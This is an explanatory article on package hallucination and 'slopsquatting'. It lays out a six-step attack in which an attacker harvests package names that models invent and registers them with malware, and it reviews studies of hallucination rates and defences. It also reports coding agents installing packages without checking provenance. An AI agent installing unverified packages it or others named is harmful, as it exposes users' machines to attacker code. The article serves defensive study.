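# Can Package Hallucination Be Eliminated in the Model? The Case for Fixing the Source, the Evidence and the Remaining Risk

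## What package hallucination is and how attackers use it

Package hallucination occurs when a large language model writes code that names a software package that does not exist. Anyone can claim an unused name on the largest public package indexes, so an attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one, put malicious code behind it and wait for the model's users to install it. This attack has been called slopsquatting since April 2025. Researchers have tried to stop it both by changing the models so that they invent fewer names and by checking the names afterwards. A central question in much of their work is how far changing the models can reduce the problem.

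### Packages, registries and install names

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. For common jobs, such as fetching a web page or reading a spreadsheet, they install a package, which is reusable code that somebody else has published. Most packages are in a registry, a public index that a command-line tool searches by name. Python's main registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and developers install from it by typing `pip install` and the package's name. JavaScript's is npm, and the command is `npm install`. The tool looks up the exact name, downloads whatever it finds there, and then downloads any other packages that one depends on. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the source of most of the early data on package hallucination, reports 5.1 million packages on npm and 573,000 on PyPI.

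Anyone with an account can publish to either registry under any name that is not taken, and no person has to approve the code first. However, npm has begun to scan new packages automatically before anyone can install them, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). The scan typically takes about five minutes, and npm may hold a package for manual review or block it. Because the scan looks for malware, a package with an odd name and clean code should pass. npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy states that the registry does not proactively search for squatted names, and that it does not consider a name valid just because it is in use.

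PyPI acts later, after somebody reports a package that is already public. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how administrators can block installation of a reported project while they investigate it. They did this about 140 times in the feature's first months, with one full-time security employee on staff. The volume is large for such a small team. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 900 new projects a day and over 2,800 malware reports in about a year.

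Installing a package can run its code before the developer has used it. Codethink's *PyPI Security* (2023) warns that `pip install` fetches and runs a stranger's code, and that developers should check a package before installing it, because hooks in Python's build system can run code during installation. For years, npm packages could also carry scripts that ran automatically on installation, and npm once defended these as more useful than risky. Since version 12 of the npm tool, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July 2026, the scripts of a project's dependencies are off unless the developer allows them. GitHub explained that attackers liked install scripts because they did not have to wait for a program to use the package. The new default stops this for developers who have upgraded, but a package's code still runs once a program loads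 it.

Package names cause a further problem because the name a Python developer installs can differ from the name the code imports. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* gives the example of Pillow, an image library. The developer types `pip install Pillow` but writes `import PIL`, because Pillow began as a separately maintained copy of an older library called PIL. By convention the two names match, but PyPI does not enforce this, and several packages may provide the same import name. The guide warns against installing whatever name appears in an import line, since the resulting package could be unintended or even malicious. The two names can also differ in JavaScript. Someone who runs generated code and gets an error about a missing module therefore has to find the install name, and an obvious way to do that is to ask the model that wrote the code.

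### Slopsquatting and its relatives

Researchers usually count a package name as a hallucination if it is missing from a copy of the registry's full list. The result depends on the date of the copy, because once somebody registers the name, the package exists and the name no longer counts, even though the model generated it before there was any such package.

The word "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation in April 2025 between Andrew Nesbitt, a developer of tools for package registries, and Seth Larson, a security engineer at the Python Software Foundation. Nesbitt (2025) recalls in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that they were discussing the logs in which a registry records requests for packages that do not exist. A registry could use such a log to see which invented names developers try to install, and an attacker could use it to choose which names to claim. Larson suggested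 the word and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. It combines "typosquatting" with "AI slop", a rude term for low-effort generated content, as Dustin Kirkland of the company Chainguard explained in ITPro's *‘Slopsquatting’ is a new risk for vibe coding developers*.

Typosquatting is an older attack that involves registering a name similar to a popular package's, say with two letters swapped, and waiting for people to mistype. Nesbitt (2025), in *Typosquatting in package managers*, dates it to at least 2016, when the student Nikolai Tschacher uploaded misspelled packages to three registries for his bachelor's thesis. More than 17,000 machines ran his code, half of them with administrator rights. Slopsquatters instead take names from a model's output, and these need not resemble the name of any real package.

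Dependency confusion exploits real package names that are used only inside a company. Suppose a firm keeps an internal package at version 1.2.0 in its private registry, and an attacker publishes version 99.0.0 of a package with the same name on npm. Some configurations check both registries and prefer the higher version, so the firm's machines install the attacker's code. The security researcher Alex Birsan got into more than 35 large companies this way, including Apple and Microsoft, and published the method in 2021. His slowest step was finding the internal names. Nesbitt suggested that a model trained on leaked company code might spare an attacker this step by offering internal names to developers as if they were public. He called the idea speculative and knew of no documented case.

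### The attack, step by step

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, lay the attack out as a chain that begins with the attacker's prompt and ends on the victim's machine. With `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` standing for the invented package, and with one step added for choosing among candidates, it runs like this:

1. The attacker puts ordinary programming questions to a model that many developers use, for instance how to read a certain file format in Python, and saves the answers.
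2. A script pulls the package names out of the answers and looks each one up on PyPI. `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` is not there, so nobody owns it.
3. The attacker asks the same questions again, many times over, and keeps the names that come back.
4. The attacker registers `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` and uploads malicious code under it, perhaps with documentation and a GitHub page that make the project look genuine.
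5. A developer asks the same model a similar question. The answer includes the line `pip install PLACEHOLDER-NAME`.
6. The developer runs the command, or a coding agent (an AI system that writes code and also executes commands) runs it for them. Before step 4 it would have ended in an error message. Now it succeeds, and the attacker's code runs either during installation or when the program first loads the package.

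If the developer publishes software that depends on the package, everyone who installs that software also gets the malicious code.

In the threat model of Spracklen and colleagues, the attacker cannot retrain or tamper with the model and only needs to query the same one as the victims. The attack works only if the victims install what the model recommends without checking it properly. The attacker must also be able to claim the invented name, which is harder in some programming languages than in others. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a 2024 post, Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, found many false names for Go and .NET that an attacker could not use. Go has no central registry, and many of the false addresses pointed to web domains or GitHub accounts that already had owners. The .NET registry reserves certain prefixes, such as those of Microsoft and Google. Python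 and JavaScript offer less protection of this kind, which is one reason most of the research concerns them.

### How predictable the invented names are

An attacker who registers a hallucinated package name is unlikely to benefit unless models repeat that name. Spracklen and colleagues measured this repetition on models that were current in early 2024. Their full experiment drew 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found 205,474 distinct package names that did not exist. For the repetition test, they used four of the models and only Python. They took 500 prompts that had already produced a hallucination, ran each one ten more times and counted how often the original false name returned. It returned all ten times in 43% of cases, more than once in 58% and never in 39%. Because most names either returned every time or never did, an attacker can find the ones that recur with a handful of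 repeated queries.

The 43% applies only to prompts that had already produced a hallucination once, and each rerun used identical wording, whereas real victims will phrase the question in their own way. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package names at a temperature of 0.01, a setting that leaves almost no randomness in a model's choice of words. If the repetition test kept that setting, a chat assistant at the more usual 0.7 to 1 would probably repeat itself less. Lanyado reported lower repetition rates, though even the lowest would leave an attacker with names worth registering. He put 20 questions to each of four commercial models 100 times and gave rates from 13.6% for GPT-3.5 to 24.2% for a Cohere model, but he did not define the measure closely enough to compare it with the 43%.

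Names were much less stable across models. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct false names came from a single model. This surprised them because their 16 models included close relatives, such as three GPT models and three DeepSeek models, which had presumably been trained on much the same text. An attacker in 2024 therefore had to sample the model that the intended victims used. However, Lanyado found 215 names that all four of his models produced, and an attacker who registers one of these can reach users of all four.

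Most of the false names were also not misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues measured how many single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions separated each false Python name from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% (10,263 of 76,489) were within two edits, and 48.6% were six or more away. Guessing likely typos is a poor way to find these names, so an attacker has to query the model. Registries have considered blocking typosquats by refusing new names that are too similar to popular ones. When PyPI's developers discussed such a rule, Nesbitt reports, 18 of 40 known typosquats were within two edits of their targets. A two-edit limit would catch nearly half of those typosquats but miss six in seven of the false Python names.

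### Lanyado's test with a harmless package

Spracklen and colleagues chose not to register any of the hallucinated names they found, for ethical reasons, but Lanyado had already registered one that he found himself. The models he tested repeatedly gave a false install name for the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Users install the real tool as an optional part of a package with a different name, so the mistake came from the same mismatch between install names and the names people see in use. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the false name, and a second one under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. He reported that the first package had more than 30,000 "authentic downloads" in three months.

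The false name also appeared in other people's projects. He created the package in December 2023, and by February the installation instructions for a research project at Alibaba included installing it, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

The 30,000 downloads can't be read as a count of people whom a model misled. One automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times. Comparison with the nonsense package corrects for scanners that fetch everything new, but not for machines that follow the instructions of real projects, which would fetch only the plausible name. The count also doesn't show why each download happened. Anyone who knew the tool could have guessed the false name without a model, and after February some users presumably copied it from Alibaba's page. A news summary, *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*,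 gives a lower count for the same period, more than 15,000, and treats the cause of the downloads as unclear. Lanyado also tested only one name, which was unusually believable, and most invented names would surely attract fewer downloads. His test does establish that an invented name can draw thousands of installations once a package is published under it, and that a well-resourced company's researchers can pass the name on without noticing.

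### Where a defence can act

A defence can stop the attack at three points. A model's developers can change its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine what it writes, to make false names less likely. They can also intervene during generation without changing the weights, for example by adding real package names to the prompt or blocking names that aren't on a permitted list. Or a tool, a registry, an employer or the user can check the package after generation, before anyone installs it. The first two are upstream defences, or model-level fixes, and the third is a downstream defence.

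## The argument for fixing the model instead of filtering its output

The simplest defence against hallucinated packages is a filter that looks up every name a model writes and discards those missing from the registry. Spracklen and colleagues rejected this defence in 2024, because an attacker can add a name to the registry at any time. They argued for stopping the model from writing false names at all. Their argument takes up little more than a paragraph, but it rests on four premises:

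1. Users install the packages a model names without checking them properly.
2. A filter that asks only whether a name exists will accept the name once an attacker registers it.
3. A curated list of good packages does better, but it is blunt and needs constant checking and updating.
4. Nobody can exploit a name that the model never writes, whoever the user is.

Premises 2 and 3 are in the passage. Premise 1 is part of the paper's threat model, and premise 4 is the unstated reason for working "at the source". Spracklen and colleagues concluded that preventing hallucinations takes less maintenance than filtering them and gives more reliable output. Joseph Spracklen, the lead author, repeated the case in a podcast interview, ReversingLabs' *The Threat of Package Hallucinations* (2025). He considered it ideal to change the model's behaviour before it generates anything, though he said most people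 who hear about the problem think a list of approved names would solve it.

### Before and after generation

Spracklen and colleagues call filters "post-generation" techniques, and they tested three "pre-generation" techniques of their own. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. Retrieval adds the names of relevant real packages to the prompt. In self-refinement, a program asks the model whether the packages it has just named are valid, and requests a new answer if the model rejects any.

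Self-refinement is an odd fit for this group because the model is asked to check the package names after it has already written them. This makes it a filter, but one that checks names against what the model learned in training instead of against the registry. One advantage is that an attacker can't affect a model that has already finished training by registering a name.

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) classify methods differently, separating "proactive" ones, which modify the model, from "reactive" ones, which intervene while it is in use. Retrieval is reactive, as is constrained decoding, which blocks text outside a permitted set as the model writes. Spracklen and colleagues object that reactive methods treat symptoms and leave the weights unchanged. Their own method, Adaptive Unlearning, repeatedly finds prompts that make a model invent packages and trains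 the model to avoid the invented names.

"Retrieval" has also referred to two different methods. In the 2024 experiments, it supplied real package names before the model answered. In their 2025 article, Spracklen and colleagues described a system that compares the model's output with a list of published packages, and they warned that, like a plain filter, it would accept a hallucinated name that someone had registered. Any method that relies on a list of real packages has this weakness if an attacker could have added a package to the list, so neither pair of labels shows which methods have it. Even a change to the model's weights can have it, since Adaptive Unlearning determines which names to suppress by checking them against a copy of PyPI's list.

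### One name and two filters

Suppose a model often writes `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` in answer to a common question, and an attacker registers that name on PyPI on 1 June with malicious code. One company's filter checks names against the live registry, while another's uses a list of PyPI names copied on 1 January.

| When the developer asks | Filter using the live registry | Filter using the January list |
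|---|---|---|
| 31 May, before registration | Rejects the name | Rejects the name |
| 1 June, the day of registration | Accepts the name | Rejects the name |
| 1 December, malware still undetected | Accepts the name | Rejects the name, until somebody updates the list |

In May the live filter correctly rejects the name, but the developer is in no danger, because `pip install PLACEHOLDER-NAME` would fail with an error anyway. From 1 June the filter accepts the name, and the same command downloads the malware. A bare existence check therefore adds almost nothing at installation, when pip already looks up the name. It can help earlier by keeping an unregistered name out of project files and instructions, where it might otherwise remain until an attacker registers it.

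If nobody has noticed the malware by December, the package has six months of history and may look more trustworthy than it did in June. If PyPI has removed it, the live filter rejects the name again. npm staff sometimes replace malware with a harmless placeholder package under the same name, which a filter would accept.

The January list rejects the name on all three dates because the attacker registered it after the list was made. Premise 2 therefore holds for bare checks against the current registry but not for checks against a copy older than the attack. However, the old copy also rejects every genuine package published since January. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 857,000 names on PyPI in July 2026, about 50% more than at the time of the 2024 study. A list from the time of that study would now reject about a third of the registry.

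Churilov, an independent researcher, ran into this problem when he repeated the 2024 study on five newer models. The first versions of his paper used package lists from 2025 to decide which names were false. In November 2026, he checked 2,464 of the supposed hallucinations against the live registries and found that 161 were packages that had already existed when the models named them. Regular updates would avoid such errors, but they would also remove the protection unless somebody checks the additions. Refreshing the January list in December, for example, would add `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` along with the genuine packages.

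### Do users install what the model names?

Spracklen and colleagues assumed premise 1 without testing it. Downloads of Lanyado's harmless package suggest that some people do install packages with hallucinated names, though the download count can't show how many.

There is better evidence about coding agents and assistants, which seem to check very little. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports a preregistered audit, in which the researchers fixed their plan before running any trials. They had assistants work with six open-source research projects, three in high-performance computing and three in quantum computing. Before installing the software, the assistant opened evidence of where it came from in only 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), and it never ran a command to verify that evidence. The projects were all real, so the audit doesn't show how often an assistant would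 install a package with an invented name. But an assistant that doesn't look for such evidence would presumably not notice that it was missing.

Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a test closer to an attack. Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies for llms.txt files, which websites publish for AI models to read. Of the 8,265 files they found, 120 pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that would contact their server from any machine that ran them, and the first response came within an hour.

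So Premise 1 is believable for some users and many agents, though nobody seems to have measured how common such trust is. If users don't check, a defence that relies on their care will fail, but an automatic check in the assistant, the package manager or a company's network also protects careless users. The premise is therefore a reason to prefer automatic defences, and changing the model is only one of them.

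### How often somebody registers the names

Premise 2 concerns what an attacker could do, and Churilov measured how often anybody does it. In April 2026 he collected 199,840 answers from five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In November, following a preregistered plan, he checked the package names in those answers against the live registries. He counted a name as missing only if two separate lookups failed to find it in each of two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names that had not existed when the models wrote them.

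Not all of these were attacks. One package had carried malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of malicious registrations could be anywhere from one to 23.

In November a live existence filter would still have rejected 2,257 of the 2,282 names, or 99%, but any developer who tried to install one of those would have got an error anyway. The filter would have accepted the 25 names that somebody had registered, which were the only ones that could have done any harm.

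Churilov could also test whether publishing hallucinated names attracts registrations, because he had published some by mistake. His list of names that all five models invented was in a public repository from 30 April to 7 November 2026. He compared names on the list with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that four of the five models had invented. He found registrations for none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The registration rate was about two percentage points lower for the published names, which could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher).

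This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%, so it could have missed a doubling. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and Churilov found one public copy of the repository. Attackers also could not register many of the names. Churilov had sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, who told him that their existing rules left only 41 of its more than 100 Python names open to registration.

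Before the study began, at least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware, which the registries later removed. Thirteen were on npm, where placeholders now occupy them. Outsiders can't claim these names while the placeholders stay. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist. Churilov considers such names natural targets because the models still suggest them. His data do not show whether the original attackers took the names from a model's output or chose them for another reason, such as a resemblance to a popular package.

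### Packages that exist but are the wrong ones

A name can also pass an existence check and still be a mistake. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector that looks up each name on PyPI and, if it exists, runs a classifier on the name and its registry record to flag packages that look fake. On Python code from two Llama models, the detector flagged names 179 times. In half of these cases the name was already on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have missed it. Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

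That description probably overstates the problem. The classifier labeled the packages from their metadata, which does not prove that any of them was malicious. The detector also collects names from import lines, and `pil` alone accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages. `PIL` is the import name for Pillow, so many of those flags may come from working code.

Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, took four of Raj and Sahu's examples and looked them up on PyPI on 2 September 2026. All four existed, and none was the package a developer would probably have wanted:

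| Name on PyPI | What Schipper found | Package the developer probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| `pil` | A long-dormant package | `pillow` |
| `faiss` | A single release, from 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `tabula` | A formatter for text tables, last released in 2012 | `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDFs |
| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory | `haystack-ai`, a framework for building AI applications |

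Schipper did not report malware in any of the four packages. Strictly, none of them is a package hallucination, because all were in the registry well before the models named them. His check shows that a developer can't learn from a registry lookup whether a package is the right one for the job. This limits model-level fixes too. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge in *LLM Ghostbusters* that their labels record only whether a name is on PyPI, not whether the code uses the package correctly. Training on such labels would treat `pip install tabula` as a valid answer to a question about PDFs.

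Existence checks can also reject correct code. The JavaScript framework Ember lets programmers import `@ember/service`, but npm has no separate package of that name, so a lookup would fail. Schipper found a similar case in a month of logs from his own coding agents. The agents had proposed 34 distinct package names, and the only one missing from the registries was a tool he had written himself and never published. The first version of his script had also mistaken three ordinary words in the agents' prose, including "both", for package names. The registries contained packages under all three, so an existence check would have accepted them. One developer's logs are too small a sample to estimate an error rate.

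A filter that checks more than whether a package exists can catch some registered names, as Raj and Sahu's classifier is meant to do. Premise 2 does not rule out such a filter, but the filter would still have to withstand attackers who adapt to it. Two features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, provide 82% of the classifier's signal. An attacker could supply both by adding a second maintainer account and linking to an ordinary-looking repository.

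### Who maintains the list

Premise 3 is that curated lists take continual work to maintain. Spracklen and colleagues accept that a list of known good packages, chosen by popularity, for instance, would work better than an existence filter, but they call it a "blunt and reactive approach" that somebody has to keep verifying and updating. Yet their own retrieval method uses such a list. They built its database from the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI, about 3.5% of the registry at the time, and somebody would have to update it as packages were added and removed.

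Unlike a filter, the database suggests packages without excluding others, so the model can still recommend a good package that isn't in the database. For the same reason, the database can't prevent the model from inventing a name.

Changing the weights does not remove the need for upkeep either. All 16 models in the 2024 study invented Python packages more often when asked about recent topics. Spracklen and colleagues attributed this partly to the cost of keeping a model's knowledge current, noting that training the CodeLlama family had taken 1.4 million GPU-hours. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but they said it generally does not improve a model's overall knowledge of the world. A text file of package names is far easier to update. Fixing the model spares users from maintaining such a list, but the model's developer takes on the maintenance work.

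In the 2024 study, models that named fewer distinct packages hallucinated less, and Spracklen and colleagues suggested that code-writing models should keep to a smaller set of well-known packages. A model that followed this advice would miss good but obscure ones, as a filter based on popularity would.

The objection matters most to individuals and small firms. In the ReversingLabs interview, Spracklen acknowledged that larger organisations had recognised the wider problem of malicious packages long before. He thought many of them allow installations only from internal repositories of vetted packages, and some companies sell vetting as a service. He called filtering imperfect, but these organisations already have someone doing the upkeep criticised in premise 3.

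### What "never writes" would require

Premise 4 is nearly true by definition. If a model never writes `PLACEHOLDER-NAME`, an attacker who registers it gets nothing from that model's users, and the users don't need to know about the risk. But fine-tuning and unlearning have only made false names rarer, so the premise applies fully only to names the model no longer writes at all.

Even a large reduction can leave many hallucinated names for an attacker to exploit. The model with the lowest rate in Churilov's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, mentioned hallucinated packages 1,098 times in answer to 39,969 prompts, under 605 different names. Adaptive Unlearning cut the rate by 88% in its better result, on a much smaller model. If a fix did as well on Haiku, about 130 mentions would remain. Spracklen and colleagues argue in their 2025 article that, with tens of millions of code completions a day, a rate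 of a fraction of a percent would still produce tens of thousands of false names. They doubted that anyone could eliminate hallucinations completely without a fundamental change to how language models are built.

The average rate also doesn't show which hallucinated names remain after a fix. Attackers want names that recur, so a fix that removed thousands of one-off names but left a few persistent ones would lower the rate without improving security much. A fix aimed at the most repeated names could improve security more than the change in the rate suggests.

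Fixing a model protects only the people who use that model. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models he tested had invented. He suggests that the models learned the names from the same public texts or overextended the same naming conventions, and he notes that further training by one provider would not remove such a name from other providers' models. An attacker who had registered one of these names could therefore still reach users of the other models.

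A model can also pass on a false name it did not invent. In the test that Schneier on Security described, the unregistered names came from companies' own documentation. Training a model not to invent packages might not stop an agent from reading `PLACEHOLDER-NAME` in a file written for it and installing the package as instructed.

### Upstream instead of downstream, or as well

There is good reason to fix the model itself, especially for people who have no other protection. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen and colleagues point out that a correction to the weights works even where nothing checks the output, and it doesn't delay answers. A filter has to run on every answer and doesn't reduce how often the model hallucinates, so if it rejects an answer and requests another, the model may invent a package again.

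They state that their method "does not replace inference-time verification", meaning checks made while the model is in use. In their 2025 article, they called for "shared responsibility", with model developers treating hallucination as a primary measure of quality and programmers requiring a person to verify every new package. Both positions are more consistent with fixing the model as well as filtering its output than with fixing it instead of filtering. So are the argument's premises, once each is limited to what the evidence supports.

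A rough formula shows how the two kinds of defence combine. Let *h* be the chance that an answer contains an invented name, *m* the chance that an attacker has registered that name with malware, and *d* the share of such packages that later checks stop. The chance that an answer leads a trusting user to install malware is then about

*h* × *m* × (1 − *d*).

Cutting *h* by 88% cuts this risk by 88%. Adding a check that stops half of the malicious packages brings the total reduction to 94%, assuming the model-level fix and the check fail independently. The reduction could be smaller if an attacker searched for names that got past both.

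For a filter that only checks whether a package exists, *d* is about zero, because every package that contributes to *m* is already in the registry. A company that has switched to a model with fewer hallucinations would therefore gain little by adding such a filter. It would gain more from a check that examines registered packages, for instance their age or code.

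## How the hallucination rate is measured and where it stands

Published estimates of how often models invent packages range from 0.22% to 63%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in how the studies measure the rate. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had a rate of about 5% in one study and 25% in another, both for Python.

### Two rates that can disagree

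Most researchers use one of two rates. The mention-level rate is the share of package mentions that are false:

mention-level rate = hallucinated package mentions ÷ all package mentions

The generation-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false name:

generation-level rate = answers with at least one hallucinated name ÷ all answers

Refusals affect the two rates differently. An answer that declines the request names no packages, so it has no effect on the mention-level rate. It still counts as an answer, however, and so lowers the generation-level rate. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 prompts and name two packages in every answer they give, but Model B refuses 400 of the prompts:

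| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 | 400 |
| Package mentions | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Hallucinated mentions, each in a different answer | 80 | 60 |
| Mention-level rate | 80 ÷ 2,000 = 4% | 60 ÷ 1,200 = 5% |
| Generation-level rate | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |

Model B is more likely to be wrong when it names a package, but fewer of its answers contain a false name because it gives less help.

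Churilov found the same reversal in real models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate of his five models but the lowest generation-level rate, because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. About 3.1% of its other answers contained a false name, which would put it in the middle of the five. He counted empty answers and the reply "none" as refusals, so some of them may have been sensible responses to prompts that needed no code.

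The generation-level rate is closer to *h* in the formula above, the chance that an answer contains an invented name. The mention-level rate is better for comparing how reliably models name packages, since a model can't improve it just by refusing more often.

The method of averaging can also change the measured rate. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports the mention-level rate both pooled over all names and as the average of each prompt's rate. For Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 1.5B model, asked for Rust packages, the pooled rate was 63.1% and the average was 39.8%. The pooled rate was higher because longer lists have more weight in it, and the model's longest lists tended to contain the highest share of false names.

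### Finding the names and checking them

To calculate either rate, researchers have to extract the package names from each answer and decide which are false. Install commands are the clearest source, because they give the exact name that the package manager will look up. But Spracklen and colleagues found install commands in only about 7% of the output they collected in 2024, so they also asked each model which packages its code required and which would help with the original task. They did not take names from import lines, which refer to modules rather than packages. Churilov used both import lines and install commands, then tried to remove the errors that import lines cause.

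Several kinds of error inflate the measured rate. One is checking names only against PyPI's list of packages, which counts modules such as `os`, `math` and `json` as hallucinations. They are not packages on PyPI because they belong to the standard library, which comes with Python and needs no separate installation. Djire and colleagues measured the effect on eight small models. With default settings, the Python rate was 32.3% without accounting for the standard library and 24.7% after accounting for it, so nearly a quarter of the apparent hallucinations were standard library modules. The overestimate reached 9.4 percentage points when the models reviewed and revised their own answers. For Ruby, it was at most 2.5 points.

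This error can change which method looks better. With the standard library included, self-review had a slightly lower Python hallucination rate than always choosing the most probable next token (19.0% against 19.3%). When the standard library was excluded, its rate was higher (28.4% against 27.4%).

The error does not affect all earlier evaluations, although Djire and colleagues describe it as a general flaw. Churilov found no standard-library modules among his supposed hallucinations, even though he first checked them against Spracklen and colleagues' published package lists. It is therefore unclear how much the error raised the 2024 rates, if at all.

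Import names were a larger problem for Churilov. `import PIL` is correct code, but a naive check may treat the import name as a package name. When he revised his results in November 2026, the count of hallucinated mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions he removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from his outdated lists, and 44 were strings that the registries would not accept as names. These kinds of corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

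He still counted an import name as a hallucination if a model had also given it as a package to install, since the install command would fetch whatever was registered under that name. His table of import names covers only about 1,157 common cases, so the count probably still includes some correct import lines.

Simple extraction bugs can matter even more. The first version of Raj and Sahu's detector counted ordinary words such as "github" and abbreviations such as `np` as package names, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to produce an acceptable answer to 79% of 70 prompts. After they fixed the extraction and added a table of 24 import names, it failed on 30% of 60 prompts. The two prompt sets overlapped but differed, so the fixes may not explain the whole drop.

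Other errors make the rate look too low. If an attacker has already registered a hallucinated name, a recent package list will include it as real. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues, who used lists from 10 January 2024, regarded their rates as lower bounds. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) counted a package as real only if it was registered before the model's training data ended, so a name that an attacker registered later still counted as a hallucination. This rule works for a model that relies on memory, but it would wrongly count as hallucinations any new packages that an assistant had correctly found by searching the web.

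Extraction can also miss names. Churilov's program reads only the first package in a `pip install` command, and it ignores requirements files and newer installation tools such as uv.

### The 2024 baseline

The usual point of comparison is the study by Spracklen and colleagues, which covered 16 models and 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%, for a small DeepSeek model.

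Both "best" figures are for Python alone, according to the detailed results. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 4.00% in JavaScript, and its rate for the two languages together works out at about 3.8%. The DeepSeek model's JavaScript rate was 27.45%, twice its Python rate. The average rate across all the models was 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript.

The commercial and open models also differed in size, so the comparison between them partly reflects that difference. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, while most of the open ones had between 1 and 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The researchers also ran the open models in a compressed form, as people with ordinary hardware might, but expected this to have little effect.

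### Rates in 2026

Churilov reused the prompts from the 2024 study. About half were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and a language model had written the rest from descriptions of popular packages. In April 2026 he put each of the 39,969 prompts once to each of his five models. These are the results after his November checks against the live registries, in percent:

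| Model | Refusals | False share of all mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with a false name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11 | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51 | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

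The mention-level rates run from 3.63% to 5.02%, and the generation-level rates from 2.15% to 3.39%. Earlier versions of the paper gave a mention-level range of 4.62% to 6.10%, which is out of date but may still appear in articles written before November 2026.

The differences among Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini at the mention level are small enough to be due to chance. Both Claude models did better than these three, and the smaller one, Haiku, did better than Sonnet. Churilov at first attributed Haiku's lead partly to extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. He withdrew this explanation after discovering that his program had never turned the feature on, and he now has no explanation for the result.

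For all five models, the share of package mentions that were hallucinated was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher in Python than in JavaScript. In 2024, JavaScript had the higher rate on average. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, performed about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed at the frontier. However, DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the larger open models in the 2024 study, so its result is little evidence of how the smaller models that people run on their own computers would perform.

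Three details of the experiment could have affected the rates. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, to save money. DeepSeek may have replaced the model behind its service during the test or shortly afterwards. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would probably make the rates too low.

### How far the rates have changed since 2024

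Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at about the level of the best commercial models of 2024. His lowest rate, Haiku's 3.63%, is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but Haiku's rate covers Python and JavaScript together, while GPT-4 Turbo's covers only Python. In Python alone, Haiku's rate was higher, at 4.38%. In JavaScript, it was about half GPT-4 Turbo's, at 2.04% compared with 4.00%.

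Taken at face value, the averages also show that models have improved greatly in JavaScript and become slightly worse in Python. The three commercial models of 2024 averaged about 4.5% in Python and 6.0% in JavaScript, while the five models of 2026 averaged 5.3% and 2.4%.

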